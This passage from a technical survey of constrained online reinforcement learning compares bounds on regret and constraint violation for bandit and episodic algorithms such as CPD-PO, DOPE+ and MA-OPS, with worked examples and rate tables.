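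Tightening the threshold can offset the excess that remains after damping. In the two-arm example, a tightening of 0.017 brings the settled policy just within the limit. FlexDOME, the algorithm in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, combines regularisation with a tightening that shrinks over time.

The pessimistic-optimistic algorithm needed only enough total tightening to offset the total excess. Under strong counting, the tightening ε_t has to cover the error of each episode separately. For episodes late enough that ε_t is at most half the Slater margin, the excess in episode t is at most

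[√(2H³Φ_t) + (4H/ρ)ν_t − ε_t]₊.

Once ε_t is larger than the other two terms, the violation is zero. FlexDOME uses step sizes of t^(−5/6) and regularisation of t^(−1/6). The effect of the starting point on √Φ_t then shrinks like t^(−1/2) and that of finite steps like t^(−1/3). Estimation error and regularisation shrink only like t^(−1/6), so the margin cannot shrink faster. A margin of this size reduces the reward in every episode, and the losses add up to order T^(5/6). The margin also stops strong violation from growing, apart from logarithmic factors.

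The constant may be enormous. The theorem's margin is proportional to √(H³C), where H is the number of steps in an episode and C depends on the numbers of states, actions, steps and constraints. Even with C = 1 and H = 5, √(H³C) is about 11, more than twice the largest possible cost of an episode. The proof allows the maximum violation in each of roughly the first (H³C)³ episodes, about two million in this case.

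The experiments with FlexDOME used random problems with 20 states, five actions and five steps, and ran each algorithm five times. The theorem doesn't cover these experiments, because their margin was 100,000 times smaller than the theorem's. FlexDOME kept violation close to zero, while an unregularised learner and UOpt-RPGPD, a regularised method from 2024, oscillated and accumulated violation. With a fixed threshold, FlexDOME had slightly more regret than UOpt-RPGPD. Severe oscillation returned when FlexDOME's regularisation was removed, so the margin alone did not prevent it.

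### Switching the multiplier on and off

CPD-PO, the algorithm in *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization*, replaces the slowly changing multiplier with one that takes only two values. After each episode, it sets each constraint's multiplier to zero if the optimistic estimate of the policy's cost is within the threshold, and to (H + 1)/ρ otherwise. In the bandit example, where H = 1 and ρ = 0.2, the higher value is 10.

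The table compares this rule with a fixed multiplier of 0.8. For each policy, it gives the value of the Lagrangian under both.

| Policy | Reward | Excess cost | Lagrangian at λ = 0.8 | λ under CPD-PO | Lagrangian under CPD-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | −0.20 | 0.56 | 0 | 0.40 |
| A 60%, B 40% | 0.56 | 0 | 0.56 | 0 | 0.56 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 10 | −2.20 |

At λ = 0.8 all three policies have the same Lagrangian value, so a learner that alternates between A and B has no regret in the Lagrangian. CPD-PO's rule gives A no bonus for staying under the cost limit, and B's penalty for exceeding the limit is much larger than its gain in reward, so both fall short of the optimum.

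This holds for every policy. With one constraint, no policy beats r* by more than λ* times its excess cost, and λ* is at most H/ρ. Let Λ be the high value (H + 1)/ρ. The shortfall of policy π is then

r* − r(π) + Λ[c(π) − τ]₊ ≥ (Λ − λ*)[c(π) − τ]₊ ≥ (1/ρ)[c(π) − τ]₊ ≥ 0.

Since the shortfall is never negative, a good episode cannot cancel a bad one. Each episode's shortfall is at least as large as its strong regret and at least 1/ρ times its excess cost. So if the shortfalls add up to order √T/ρ, strong regret is at most of order √T/ρ and strong violation is at most of order √T.

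Like the plugged-in learners for knapsack problems, the policy updates need a guarantee that holds under arbitrary changes in the payoffs. CPD-PO uses an existing algorithm with such a guarantee. The real learner must also estimate costs and transitions, but the estimation errors add only terms of order √T.

A gradual learner with this multiplier stays close to the optimum in the two-arm example. With a step size of 0.01, the probability of B falls by about 0.011 after a round above the threshold and rises by about 0.001 after a round below it, so it stays between 0.389 and 0.401 once it settles. Total strong violation over 10,000 rounds is below 1, compared with about 570 for the learner that circles.

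The learner needs the Slater margin to set a high multiplier that exceeds λ*. In the earlier example, A has a cost of 0.29, B has a cost of 0.31, ρ is 0.01 and λ* is 20. If the learner assumes a margin of 0.2, its high multiplier is only 10. B's Lagrangian is then 0.8 − 10 × 0.01 = 0.7, above the optimal reward of 0.6, so the learner favours B and exceeds the threshold indefinitely. As with tightening, underestimating the margin only raises the regret bound.

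### Other ways to prevent cancellation

Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023), in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, use an augmented Lagrangian. Their learner picks the policy that maximises

r(π) − [λ + η(c(π) − τ)]₊²/(2η),

and then sets λ to the value in brackets. The penalty grows faster than the excess cost, so the best policy can be a mixture. In the two-arm example with η = 10 and λ = 0, the first policy plays B with probability 0.56 and exceeds the threshold by 0.08. That raises the multiplier to exactly 0.8, and from the second round the learner plays the 60/40 mixture.

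With an unknown model, both strong sums are of order √T. However, the learner must know a strictly safe policy and its margin, and play that policy for an initial phase. The squared penalty also rules out ordinary backward induction, so before each episode the learner has to solve a convex problem by running backward induction many times.

*An Optimistic Algorithm for online CMDPS with Anytime Adversarial Constraints* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) requires neither a safe policy nor a positive margin. Its learner penalises only the positive part of the excess, so a large weight on the penalty doesn't reward the policy for being too cautious. The weight grows as positive excesses accumulate and never falls. The learner uses optimistic mirror descent, which takes one step to predict the next occupancy measure and another to correct it. Each step requires an optimisation over all plausible occupancy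 measures. The paper's bounds on strong violation and weak regret are both of order √T. The inequality between the sums gives the same rate for strong regret, with a constant that depends on λ*.

For contextual bandits, *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (November 2026) recomputes the dual variable from scratch in each round. The learner searches for the smallest value at which the estimated cost of its policy is within the threshold. If the estimated cost jumps from above the threshold to below it at some value, the learner mixes the policies on either side of the jump. Strong regret and strong constraint violation, which sum only the positive per-round amounts, are both of order √T when the regression errors stay bounded.

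The paper tests this learner on two simulated tasks. In the first, it picks one of six controllers for a small drone, with a limit on how far the drone overshoots its target height. In the second, it picks one of eight thermostat schedules for a building, with a limit on discomfort. The learner's strong violation was between one-sixth and one-ninth that of two methods that accumulate signed violations. On the drone task, those methods took about 10,000 episodes to find the right Lagrange multiplier, compared with 1,000 for the new learner. Their policies also crossed the threshold more often than the new learner's, about four times as often on the drone task and nine times as often on the building task.

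The new learner still needs a cap above λ*. In a test with λ* at 0.31 and the cap at 0.1, discomfort in the building stayed at almost three times the limit for the whole run.

### Rates, assumptions and computing cost

The table gives each method's strong regret and violation over T rounds or episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors. The linear program is the OptCMDP algorithm of Efroni and colleagues.

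| Method | Strong regret | Strong violation | Known in advance | Work per round or episode | Current policy converges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear program, 2020 | √T | √T | no margin | linear program with about S²AH variables | not shown |
| Müller and colleagues, 2023 | √T | √T | a safe policy and its margin | many runs of backward induction | not shown |
| Müller and colleagues, 2024 | T^0.93 | T^0.93 | the margin | policy evaluation for each cost | yes |
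| UOpt-RPGPD, 2024 | T^(6/7) | T^(6/7) | a strictly safe policy exists | regularised policy update | yes |
| CPD-PO, 2024 | √T | √T | the margin | policy evaluation and one policy update | not shown |
| Zhu and colleagues, 2025 | √T, through λ* | √T | no margin | two optimisations over occupancy measures | not shown |
| FlexDOME, 2026 | T^(5/6) | near-constant | the margin | policy evaluation for each cost | yes |
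| Constrained SquareCB, 2026, bandits only | √T | √T | the margin and the distribution of contexts | search for one price | not shown |

If the strong violation is V, at most V/ε episodes exceed the threshold by ε or more. Over a million episodes, ignoring constants, a √T bound allows up to 10,000 episodes to exceed the threshold by at least 0.1, while the T^0.93 bound allows every episode to do so.

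CPD-PO has the best combination of rates and computational requirements in the episodic setting if the designer knows a lower bound on the margin. But its bounds don't show that the last policy is good, because they allow occasional large errors at any time. None of the methods in the table has both √T strong regret and proven convergence of the current policy.

### How fast the last policy converges

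Convergence of the last policy matters when a designer wants to deploy a single policy after training. The usual alternative is to pick a past policy at random. As Lu and colleagues point out, this requires storing every policy, and the one picked may violate the constraint badly.

*Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs*, from September 2026, shows that about ε^(−6) episodes are enough to bring both reward loss and excess cost down to ε in an unknown environment. The analysis of Müller and colleagues implies about ε^(−14). The improvement comes mainly from keeping the cap on the multiplier fixed. The regularised optimal multiplier then lies strictly below the cap, and the regularised optimal policy's excess is exactly νλ, as in the two-arm example. Making ν proportional to ε is therefore enough, whereas the earlier proof needed ε². The result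 also covers problems with too many states to list, if known features describe their rewards, costs and transitions.

The known lower bound is ε^(−2), and the constants are large. For a problem the learner can represent exactly, the number of episodes grows like H^16/ρ^6, where H is the number of steps and ρ is the margin. This factor alone is 16 million when H = 2 and ρ = 0.4.

FlexDOME's theorem gives a smaller count of about ε^(−4) episodes, after which the policy has no violation. But this count seems to cover only the time Φ needs to shrink. The estimation error in the same analysis decreases like t^(−1/6), which would require about ε^(−6) episodes.

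In October 2026, Lu and colleagues proved faster rates for a learner that already knows the model, in problems with no fixed end where later rewards count for less. Their simplest method makes one regularised policy update per multiplier update and needs about ε^(−5) updates. If the learner first solves the problem almost exactly for the initial multiplier, the number falls to ε^(−3.5). With n policy updates per multiplier update, it is ε^(−(2 + 3/2^n)), so two policy updates lower it to ε^(−2.75). Solving each regularised problem almost exactly gives ε^(−2).

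| Method | Model | Needed for accuracy ε |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues, 2024 | known | ε^(−10) updates |
| Müller and colleagues, 2024 | unknown | ε^(−14) episodes |
| *Last-Iterate Guarantees*, September 2026 | unknown | ε^(−6) episodes |
| Lu and colleagues, October 2026, one policy update at a time | known | ε^(−3.5) updates |
| Lu and colleagues, October 2026, inner problem solved | known | ε^(−2) updates |

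Earlier last-iterate proofs often assumed that an episode can start in any state, which is rarely true in practice. Lu and colleagues drop this assumption and allow several constraints. Their counts measure computation and don't include the episodes a learner would need to estimate an unknown model.

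## Which guarantees carry over between bandits and episodes

Bandit and episodic algorithms share most of their tools, including multipliers, tightening and baselines, but a guarantee for one setting does not automatically hold in the other. T is the number of episodes (or rounds, in a bandit), A the number of actions, S the number of states and H the number of steps. As before, d is the margin of a known baseline and ρ is the Slater margin.

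### Two transfers that need no new proof

A bandit is an episodic problem with one state and one step, so an upper bound for all episodic problems also holds for bandits. DOPE+, the algorithm of Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism*, satisfies a hard constraint with the help of a known baseline. Up to logarithmic factors, its regret is at most of order

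H^2.5 · S√(AT)/d + H⁵S³A/d².

With S = H = 1, this becomes √(AT)/d + A/d². The first term is the rate of OPB, the optimistic-pessimistic bandit algorithm.

Lower bounds transfer in the opposite direction, from bandits to episodic problems. If no algorithm can guarantee less than some regret on bandits, none can do so on a class of episodic problems that contains bandits. This holds even if the class requires H steps, because we can place the bandit in the first step and set all later rewards and costs to zero. Similarly, a lower bound for problems without constraints holds for constrained ones, since the costs can all be zero. Yu and colleagues use this to compare DOPE+ with the unconstrained lower bound of H^1.5 · √(SAT).

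A lower bound for episodic problems does not necessarily hold for bandits. For example, *Understanding Gap-Dependent Regret for Optimism-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) proves a lower bound for unconstrained problems with at least eight steps, whereas a bandit has only one. An upper bound for bandits may also fail for episodic problems, because it leaves out the difficulty of learning transitions.

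### Rescaling by episode length

The cost of an episode can reach H, while the cost of a pull is at most 1. The two-step example from earlier has a Slater margin ρ of 0.4, and the bandit with the same threshold per step has a margin of 0.2. The constraint is equally tight in both, but 1/ρ is 2.5 in the two-step example and 5 in the bandit.

Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, divide episode costs, thresholds and margins by the episode length before comparing bounds, because otherwise a worse dependence on the margin ρ can look like a better one. For example, with 20 steps and a margin of 4, 1/ρ is 0.25 and 1/ρ² is about 0.06, so the 1/ρ² dependence looks better. But the margin per step is 0.2, for which 1/ρ is 5 and 1/ρ² is 25.

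For DOPE+, the margin d equals H·d′, where d′ is the margin per step, so the leading term becomes H^1.5 · S√(AT)/d′. For a fixed d′, this term grows with H at the same rate as the unconstrained lower bound. Comparing it with a bandit whose rewards lie between 0 and 1 also requires dividing the regret by H, which leaves √H · S√(AT)/d′.

### Tightening

In 2021, *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* adapted tightening from bandits to episodes. Its primal-dual algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, finds each policy by backward induction and updates the same kind of queue as the bandit learner, using the estimated cost of the whole episode. The proof that the queue stays short requires only a policy that satisfies the constraint with a positive margin, so it also works for episodes. As in bandits, regret is of order √T and the violation of the running total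 stays bounded.

The transfer makes the constants much larger. The learner's cost estimates now also depend on estimated transitions, so it widens each confidence radius by a factor of 1 + HS. The tightening has to cover the resulting errors and is roughly

5H² · √(S³A · ln(t/δ′)/t),

where δ′ is the failure probability divided by a multiple of S²AH. For five states, two actions, three steps and 99% confidence, the tightening is still 3.8 after a million episodes, although no episode can cost more than 3. It takes about 430 million episodes to fall to half of a margin of 0.4.

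In 2026, Liu and colleagues also used a stricter threshold in the version of their sample-efficient algorithm whose final policy must not exceed the limit.

Both of these methods estimate the transition probabilities. *A Provably-Efficient Model-Free Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wei, Liu and Ying, 2021) introduces Triple-Q, which does not. For each step, state and action, Triple-Q stores one estimate of future reward and one of future utility, which serves as negative cost. It multiplies the utility estimate by a weight set by a virtual queue, adds the reward estimate, and takes the action with the highest total. It updates both estimates after each transition. Triple-Q needs about as much computation as a standard unconstrained method, and neural networks can replace its stored tables.

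A learner with a model can recompute every value as soon as the dual variable changes. Triple-Q has no model, so it has to relearn its values from new episodes. It therefore holds the dual variable fixed for a frame of T^0.6 episodes and resets its learning rates at the start of the next frame. With T equal to one million episodes, each frame lasts about 4,000 episodes and the dual variable changes about 250 times.

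The regret of Triple-Q is of order H⁴√(SA) · T^(4/5)/ρ. Ignoring the other factors, T^(4/5) is 63,000 over a million episodes, compared with 1,000 for √T. The learner doesn't need to know ρ. The violation of the running total is zero if T is large enough, but for the small problem above the theorem requires more than 10^45 episodes. Model-free learning can achieve a better rate. Yu and colleagues cite a model-free algorithm from 2024 with regret and strong violation of order √T, though it does not eliminate violation.

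### Mixing with a baseline

Mixing an untried arm with the baseline works in a bandit because the expected cost of the mixture is the weighted average of the two costs. The same is true for episodes if the learner randomly picks one of the two policies at the start and follows it to the end, but it can fail if the learner picks again at every step.

In the two-step example, suppose the baseline always takes A, at a cost of 0.2. The candidate takes B at the start and A in state y, and would take B in state x. It never reaches x, because B always leads to y, so its cost is 0.7. If the learner picks the candidate for 80% of episodes and the baseline for the rest, the expected cost is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.6, exactly the threshold. If it instead chooses between the two policies at each step, with the same probabilities, it sometimes takes the baseline's action at the start, reaches x, and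 then takes the candidate's costly action, which raises the expected cost to 0.64.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints*, analyse both ways of mixing for a floor on expected reward. Their EpsMix algorithm draws a policy once per episode, while StepMix draws at a single step within the episode. StepMix starts from policies that follow the baseline for the first h steps and an optimistic policy afterwards. It finds the smallest h for which the pessimistic reward meets the floor, then mixes that policy with the one that switches a step earlier. These two policies differ only at the step where the draw happens, so the mixture's expected reward is again a weighted average of theirs.

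When the learner draws one policy per episode, the constraint holds only on average over the draw, so the learner may follow an unsafe policy for a whole episode. In principle, a single policy that randomises within the episode would have the same expected cost, but computing it requires the transition probabilities.

As in conservative bandits, a floor on reward adds a separate term to the regret bound and leaves the √T term unchanged. The best policy earns more than the floor, so the learner eventually stops needing the baseline. Under a cost constraint, the best policy's cost often equals the threshold, so a learner that must stay safe needs some caution throughout the run.

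### Hard constraints with a known baseline

*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* also adapted OPB's approach to episodes. Its algorithm, OptPess-LP, plays the baseline until it can verify from its pessimistic estimates that the baseline has some margin. After that, it solves an episodic version of OPB's linear program before each episode. Its regret is of order H³√(S³AT)/d, plus a term that does not grow with T.

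As in OPB, the reward bonus must be large enough to offset the restriction to policies that look safe. For five states, three steps and a margin of 0.4, OptPess-LP multiplies the confidence radius of each reward by 496. Li and colleagues tested OptPess-LP on a random problem with four states, two actions and three steps, and it never switched from the baseline policy.

*DOPE* (2021) removed a factor of √S from the regret and shortened the opening phase. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the DOPE algorithm was the first to leave the baseline, but it had much higher regret than StepMix and EpsMix, which exploit the special structure of a reward floor.

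DOPE+ saves another factor of √H by bounding the effect of transition errors more carefully. This effect depends on how much the expected future cost varies between possible next states. The variances at the H steps add up to at most the variance of the episode's total cost. Since that total cost lies between 0 and H, the sum is at most of order H², whereas bounding each step's variance separately by H² would give H³. In an experiment with three states, 30 steps and 200,000 episodes, DOPE+ had lower regret than DOPE, and neither violated the constraint.

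The constants in the proof are still unusable for small problems. With five states, two actions, three steps, a million episodes and 99% confidence, the theorem adds more than 1,000 to the cost of each action, so a learner that used it would play the baseline in every episode.

*Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) uses mixing directly. Its algorithm, S-OPS, picks a candidate policy that satisfies the constraints under optimistic estimates. Once per episode, it randomly chooses between the candidate and the baseline, with a probability that is safe under pessimistic estimates. The guarantee holds even if rewards change arbitrarily between episodes. The original regret bound was of order √T/d² for margins below 1.

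In 2026, Zuo and Stradi improved this to √T/d without changing the algorithm. Let e be the amount by which the candidate's pessimistic cost exceeds the threshold, and λ the probability of playing the baseline. The mixing rule implies

λ ≤ (1 − λ) · e/d.

The sum of λ over all episodes bounds the regret from playing the baseline. The earlier analysis dropped the factor 1 − λ and so had to bound the sum of e. That sum can be large because the learner may play the candidate, and so collect data about it, in only a fraction d/H of episodes. Zuo and Stradi keep the factor, which weights each e by the probability of collecting data that reduces it. The weighted sum is of order √T, so the bound no longer has a second factor of 1/d.

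### Finding a safer baseline safely

A known baseline may have a much smaller margin than the safest available policy. Suppose a company's current strategy is an arm D with cost 0.29, so d = 0.01, and the company does not know that A is safe. The Slater margin is still 0.2, but with d = 0.01 the learner can play an untried arm in only about one round in 71.

MA-OPS, the new algorithm of Zuo and Stradi, first looks for a better baseline. It repeats these steps.

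1. Find the policy with the largest margin under optimistic estimates. This optimistic margin is at least ρ, with high probability.
2. Compute the margin of the same policy under pessimistic estimates.
3. If the known baseline's margin is at least half the optimistic margin, keep that baseline and stop. If the new policy's pessimistic margin is at least half the optimistic margin, adopt the new policy as the baseline and stop.
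4. Otherwise, mix the new policy with the known baseline so that the mixture is safe, and play the mixture until the draw selects the new policy. Update the estimates and start again.

The resulting baseline has a margin of at least ρ/2. MA-OPS uses it to run S-OPS for the remaining episodes.

To see how long the search takes, suppose T is a million, the learner examines only A, and A's observed average is exact. With the usual confidence radius, A's pessimistic cost falls below the threshold after about 690 pulls. Until then the learner has to mix A with D, which takes about 11,000 rounds of D. It can then pull A freely, and it stops after about 6,200 total pulls of A, when the pessimistic margin is 0.13 and the optimistic margin is 0.27. The new baseline reduces the factor 1/d from 100 to 7.5.

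In general, the search takes on the order of 1/(dρ) episodes. The learner needs about 1/ρ² observations to measure a margin of size ρ. Its pessimistic costs exceed the threshold by a total of about 1/ρ over these observations, and each unit of excess requires about 1/d episodes of the baseline. The regret of MA-OPS, counting only T and the margins, is therefore of order

√T/ρ + 1/(dρ).

The table compares this with the earlier results. SOLB, from *Data-Dependent Regret Bounds for Constrained MABs* (2025), is a bandit algorithm that starts from the policy with the largest margin. The last column gives each bound for d = 0.01, ρ = 0.2 and a million rounds or episodes, ignoring constants, logarithms and the size of the problem.

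| Algorithm | Setting | Margin of the known baseline | Regret | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPB, 2020 | bandits | d | √T/d | 100,000 |
| SOLB, 2025 | bandits | ρ | √T/ρ | 5,000 |
| OptPess-LP, 2021 | episodes | d | √T/d + 1/d² | 110,000 |
| DOPE+, 2024 | episodes | d | √T/d + 1/d² | 110,000 |
| S-OPS, 2024 analysis | episodes | d | √T/d² | 10,000,000 |
| S-OPS, 2026 analysis | episodes | d | √T/d | 100,000 |
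| MA-OPS, 2026 | episodes | d | √T/ρ + 1/(dρ) | 5,500 |

The advantage of MA-OPS is smaller once we include the size of the problem. With three steps and five states at each step, its search term is about 60,000/(dρ), or 30 million for these margins. Its regret bound falls below the S-OPS bound only after about 2.4 million episodes, and below the largest possible regret, which is 3 per episode, only after about 11 million.

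No safe algorithm can improve the dependence on T, d and ρ by more than logarithmic factors. Zuo and Stradi prove this using one-step problems with three actions, so the lower bound holds for both bandits and episodes. For the √T/ρ term, they compare two problems in which a high-reward action has a cost either exactly at the threshold or about 1/√T above it. The learner cannot reliably tell these problems apart in T rounds. To be safe in both, it must give lower-reward actions a total probability of about 1/(ρ√T) in every round, which adds up to √T/ρ over T rounds.

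The term 1/(dρ) comes from a case where one of two high-reward actions has margin ρ and the learner doesn't know which. A policy that is safe in either case can play these two actions with a total probability of at most about d/ρ. Each observation of them provides information of order ρ², so the learner gains about dρ of information per round and needs about 1/(dρ) rounds to tell which action it is. Until then, it mostly plays a poor baseline, so regret grows by a constant amount per round. When d = ρ, this term has the same form as the 1/d² lower bound for OPB's setting.

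Both constructions vary only the costs, so they seem to apply to bandits with fixed reward distributions too. If so, OPB's factor of 1/d is unavoidable when the baseline already has the largest margin. Stradi and colleagues prove that any algorithm whose strong violation grows more slowly than √T must incur the √T/ρ term. Optimistic linear programs avoid this term because they allow a violation of order √T.

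If no baseline is known, the learner can find one by violating the constraint for a while. CV-OPS, also from Stradi and colleagues, runs a game between one learner that minimises violation and another that picks the most violated constraint. The search ends after a number of episodes that does not depend on T, and S-OPS then takes over. But the bound on this number is proportional to 1/ρ⁴ and has very large constants. For a bandit with ρ = 0.2 and δ = 0.01, the bound exceeds 2.8 billion rounds.

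### Limits at every step

A limit on the cost of each action is harder to apply in episodes than in bandits because an action can meet the limit but lead to a state where no action does. Suppose every action in state y cost more than the limit. Taking A at the start would then be unsafe, even at a cost of 0.1, because it leads to y half the time.

*Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, 2026) defines the safe actions by working backwards from the last step. An action is safe if its mean cost is within the limit and every state it can lead to has a safe action. The paper's algorithm, SVAE, keeps every action that may still be safe and picks the most promising policy that uses only those actions. Like the doubly optimistic bandit learner, it needs no baseline and violates the limit while it learns. The total violation, counted without letting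 safe decisions offset unsafe ones, is of order H√(SAT). If every unsafe cost exceeds the limit by a fixed gap, the violation grows only as a power of log T.

Ruling out dead ends adds difficulty. If an action leads to a dead end once in 1,000 times, the learner needs about 1,000 attempts to notice. But the limits can make rewards easier to learn. If A were unsafe at the start of the two-step example, every safe episode would go to y, and the learner would not have to estimate how often it reaches x. The main term of SVAE's regret is proportional to the standard deviation of the total reward under safe policies. If that standard deviation is zero, regret is polylogarithmic in T on a fixed problem.

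When there are too many states to list, the learner has to generalise from known features, and the usual proof fails. The proof needs confidence bounds that cover every value function the learner might compute. Without constraints, similar estimates of the actions' values give similar state values, because the learner takes the maximum over the same actions. But when the safe set is estimated, moving an action's estimated cost from 0.299 to 0.301 when the limit is 0.3 can remove the best action and change the state's value abruptly.

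Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RL for Linear MDPs under Instantaneous Safety Constraints*, found that a 2021 proof had overlooked this. They repaired the proof for problems in which the learner can scale every action back towards a known safe one, so that a small change in the estimated cost changes the permitted action only slightly. Regret is again of order √T with no violation, but the bound gains a small factor that is logarithmic in the threshold. The learner has to know a safe action in every state, whereas in a linear bandit it needs only one.

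Scaling is not always possible. A car at an intersection can wait or accelerate through, but something in between may cause a collision. For some problems of this kind, Roknilamouki and colleagues add an opening phase in which the learner tries only actions close to the known safe ones. This makes the learner's estimate of the safe set stable enough for the proof to work.

### Problems with no fixed end

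Some tasks have no episodes and constrain the long-run average cost. A policy's occupancy measure is then the long-run share of time it spends on each state-action pair. These measures may no longer form a convex set, in which case the problem has no exactly equivalent linear program.

Suppose a learner can stay in a left room, with reward 0.4 and cost 0.1 per step, or in a right room, with reward 0.8 and cost 0.6. Moving between rooms takes a step with no reward or cost. If the average cost can be at most 0.3, the learner would ideally spend 40% of its time in the right room, for an average reward of 0.56. If its policy depends only on the current room, it has to keep moving between rooms to maintain this split, and each move wastes a step. It can get arbitrarily close to 0.56 by moving very rarely, but it can never reach it.

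Yu, Baek and Lee (2026) prove in *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* that strong duality still holds. They assume that the learner can travel between all states except those that it eventually leaves for good under every policy. The set of occupancy measures then lacks only some boundary points, as in the example, and their absence does not change the best achievable value or the dual function.

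The primal-dual algorithm divides the run into blocks and treats each block as an episode. For problems with known features, its regret and weak violation over T steps are of order T^(2/3), compared with T^(3/4) for a 2023 method. Over a million steps, ignoring constants, these rates give 10,000 and about 32,000. A √T rate is possible in problems with few states, but with known features, the method that achieves it is computationally inefficient.

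### Unknown features

A low-rank model also describes transitions through a few features, but the learner must learn them from data. This requires trying actions that the current policy would not choose. In *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the learner therefore follows a policy that includes random exploration and returns a different one.

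If the probability of probing shrinks like t^(−p), the returned policies have regret and weak violation of order T^(1/2 + p). Probing adds a term of order T^(1 − p) to the regret and weak violation of the policies the learner follows. With constant probing (p = 0), the returned policies achieve √T, but the added term grows linearly in T. Setting p = 1/4 balances the two terms and gives the policies the learner follows a rate of T^(3/4). For strong violation, the balanced rate is T^(7/8).

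These results do not guarantee safety in any particular episode. T counts rounds of sampling, and the bounds leave out the steps needed to reach the sampled states. A designer worried about harm during training should therefore not rely on the √T rate.

### Gaps between policies

The log T regret of ordinary bandits relies on a fixed gap between the best arm and the others. If the best policy is a mixture, other policies can be arbitrarily close to it. In the running example, playing B with probability 0.399 instead of 0.4 loses only 0.0004 in reward.

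Jiang and Ye (2024), in *Achieving Õ(1/ε) Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process*, instead measure the gap between corners of the linear program. In the example, the corners are A alone, C alone and the 60/40 mixture, and the best two differ in reward by 0.06. After identifying the best corner, the learner only has to solve a few linear equations for the probabilities. It keeps adjusting the thresholds for what it has already used, so later choices offset earlier errors. This gives logarithmic regret and violation, but not a strong guarantee, because the bounds rely on errors cancelling.

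The learner needs on the order of log²(1/ε)/(Δε) samples to find a policy within ε of the optimum in both reward and cost, where Δ is the gap. The usual worst-case bound is 1/ε². If Δ is 0.06, the two bounds are similar at ε = 0.001, ignoring constants, and the gap-dependent bound is about seven times smaller at ε = 0.0001. But the gap-dependent bound grows like S⁴ instead of S, where S is the number of states, so it is mainly useful for small problems that require high accuracy. The main result assumes that the learner can sample any state and action at will, though Jiang and Ye extend it to episodes and to learning from ordinary interaction.

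### What each transfer costs

The table leaves out constants, logarithms and, unless stated, the size of the problem.

| Result | Bandit form | Episodic form | What the transfer costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tightening, with a model | √T regret, bounded weak violation | the same rates | much larger tightening to cover transition errors |
| Tightening, without a model | no transitions to model | T^(4/5) regret, zero weak violation for large T (Triple-Q) | slow price updates and a slower rate |
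| Mixing with a baseline | one draw per round | one draw per episode | an unsafe policy may run for a whole episode |
| Hard constraint, baseline with margin d | √T/d | √T/d + 1/d² (DOPE+) | a factor of H^2.5 · S in the leading term |
| Hard constraint, search for a safer baseline | √T/ρ + 1/(dρ) | the same rate (MA-OPS) | a search that lengthens quickly with the number of states |
| Limit on every action, violations allowed | logarithmic regret and violation with fixed gaps | √T in general, polylogarithmic violation with a fixed cost gap (SVAE) | finding actions that lead to dead ends |
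| Limit on every action, known features, no violations | √T, one known baseline | √T | a known safe action in every state, and scalable actions or an opening phase |
| Long-run average, known features | √T | T^(2/3) | no equivalent linear program |
| Unknown transition features | no transitions to learn | T^(3/4) for the policies followed | random probing during training |
| Gap-dependent rate | log T with gaps between arms | log T with gaps between corners | weak sums and a factor of S⁴ |

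## Handling rewards and constraints that change over time

So far, each arm's average reward and cost have been fixed throughout the run. In practice, these averages can change, for example when a competitor cuts its prices or a new group of patients tolerates a drug less well. The standard model lets an adversary choose every round's rewards or costs before the run starts, with no restriction on how they vary. The learner is still compared with the best single policy in hindsight. Changing rewards weaken the guarantees only slightly, but changing constraints can make it impossible to keep both regret and violation small.

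### Changing rewards under a fixed constraint

If only the rewards change, the learner can still estimate which policies satisfy the constraint. In each round, it finds the policies that are safe under optimistic cost estimates and picks one with an algorithm like EXP3.P, whose guarantee holds for arbitrary payoffs. With high probability, these policies include the best permitted one in every round, so the learner can compete with it. *Beyond Primal-Dual Methods in Bandits with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* uses this argument to prove that regret and strong violation are both of order √(KT), up to logarithmic factors, without requiring a Slater margin.

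Primal-dual learners can also reach √T, but the usual proof fails when rewards change. That proof bounds regret plus Λ times violation, where Λ is the cap on the multiplier, and then uses the fact that no policy beats the best permitted reward by more than λ* times its excess cost. This limit does not hold for a learner facing changing rewards, because it can beat the best fixed policy just by choosing the right arm at the right time.

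Suppose A always earns 0.4, while B earns 0.8 in each of the first 500 rounds and nothing in the last 500. Costs are as before, and the learner uses only these two arms. Every fixed mixture of A and B earns 400 in total. A learner that plays B with probability 0.87 in the first half, and only A in the second, earns 574 and exceeds the threshold by 17.4 in total. With Λ = 10, its regret plus Λ times its violation is −174 + 174 = 0. This learner is therefore consistent with the inequality, even though its violation grows in proportion to the length of the run.

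The argument would hold again if each round's policy were compared with the best permitted policy for that round's rewards, but the learner cannot compete with that benchmark because it sees the rewards only after choosing its policy.

Two 2026 papers on episodic problems avoid duality by bounding the multiplier directly, with a drift argument like the one for the virtual queue. A high multiplier pushes the learner towards a strictly safe policy, whatever the rewards are, which lowers the multiplier again. But a learner that adjusts its policy gradually may have reduced the probability of the safe actions almost to zero. It then needs a long time to return to them, while the multiplier keeps rising.

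Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Primal-Dual Policy Optimization for Linear CMDPs with Adversarial Losses*, solve this with two changes. The learner occasionally mixes its policy with a small amount of the uniform policy, so that no action becomes too rare. It also updates the multiplier by

new λ = [(1 − c₁)λ + η(estimated cost − threshold) − c₂]₊,

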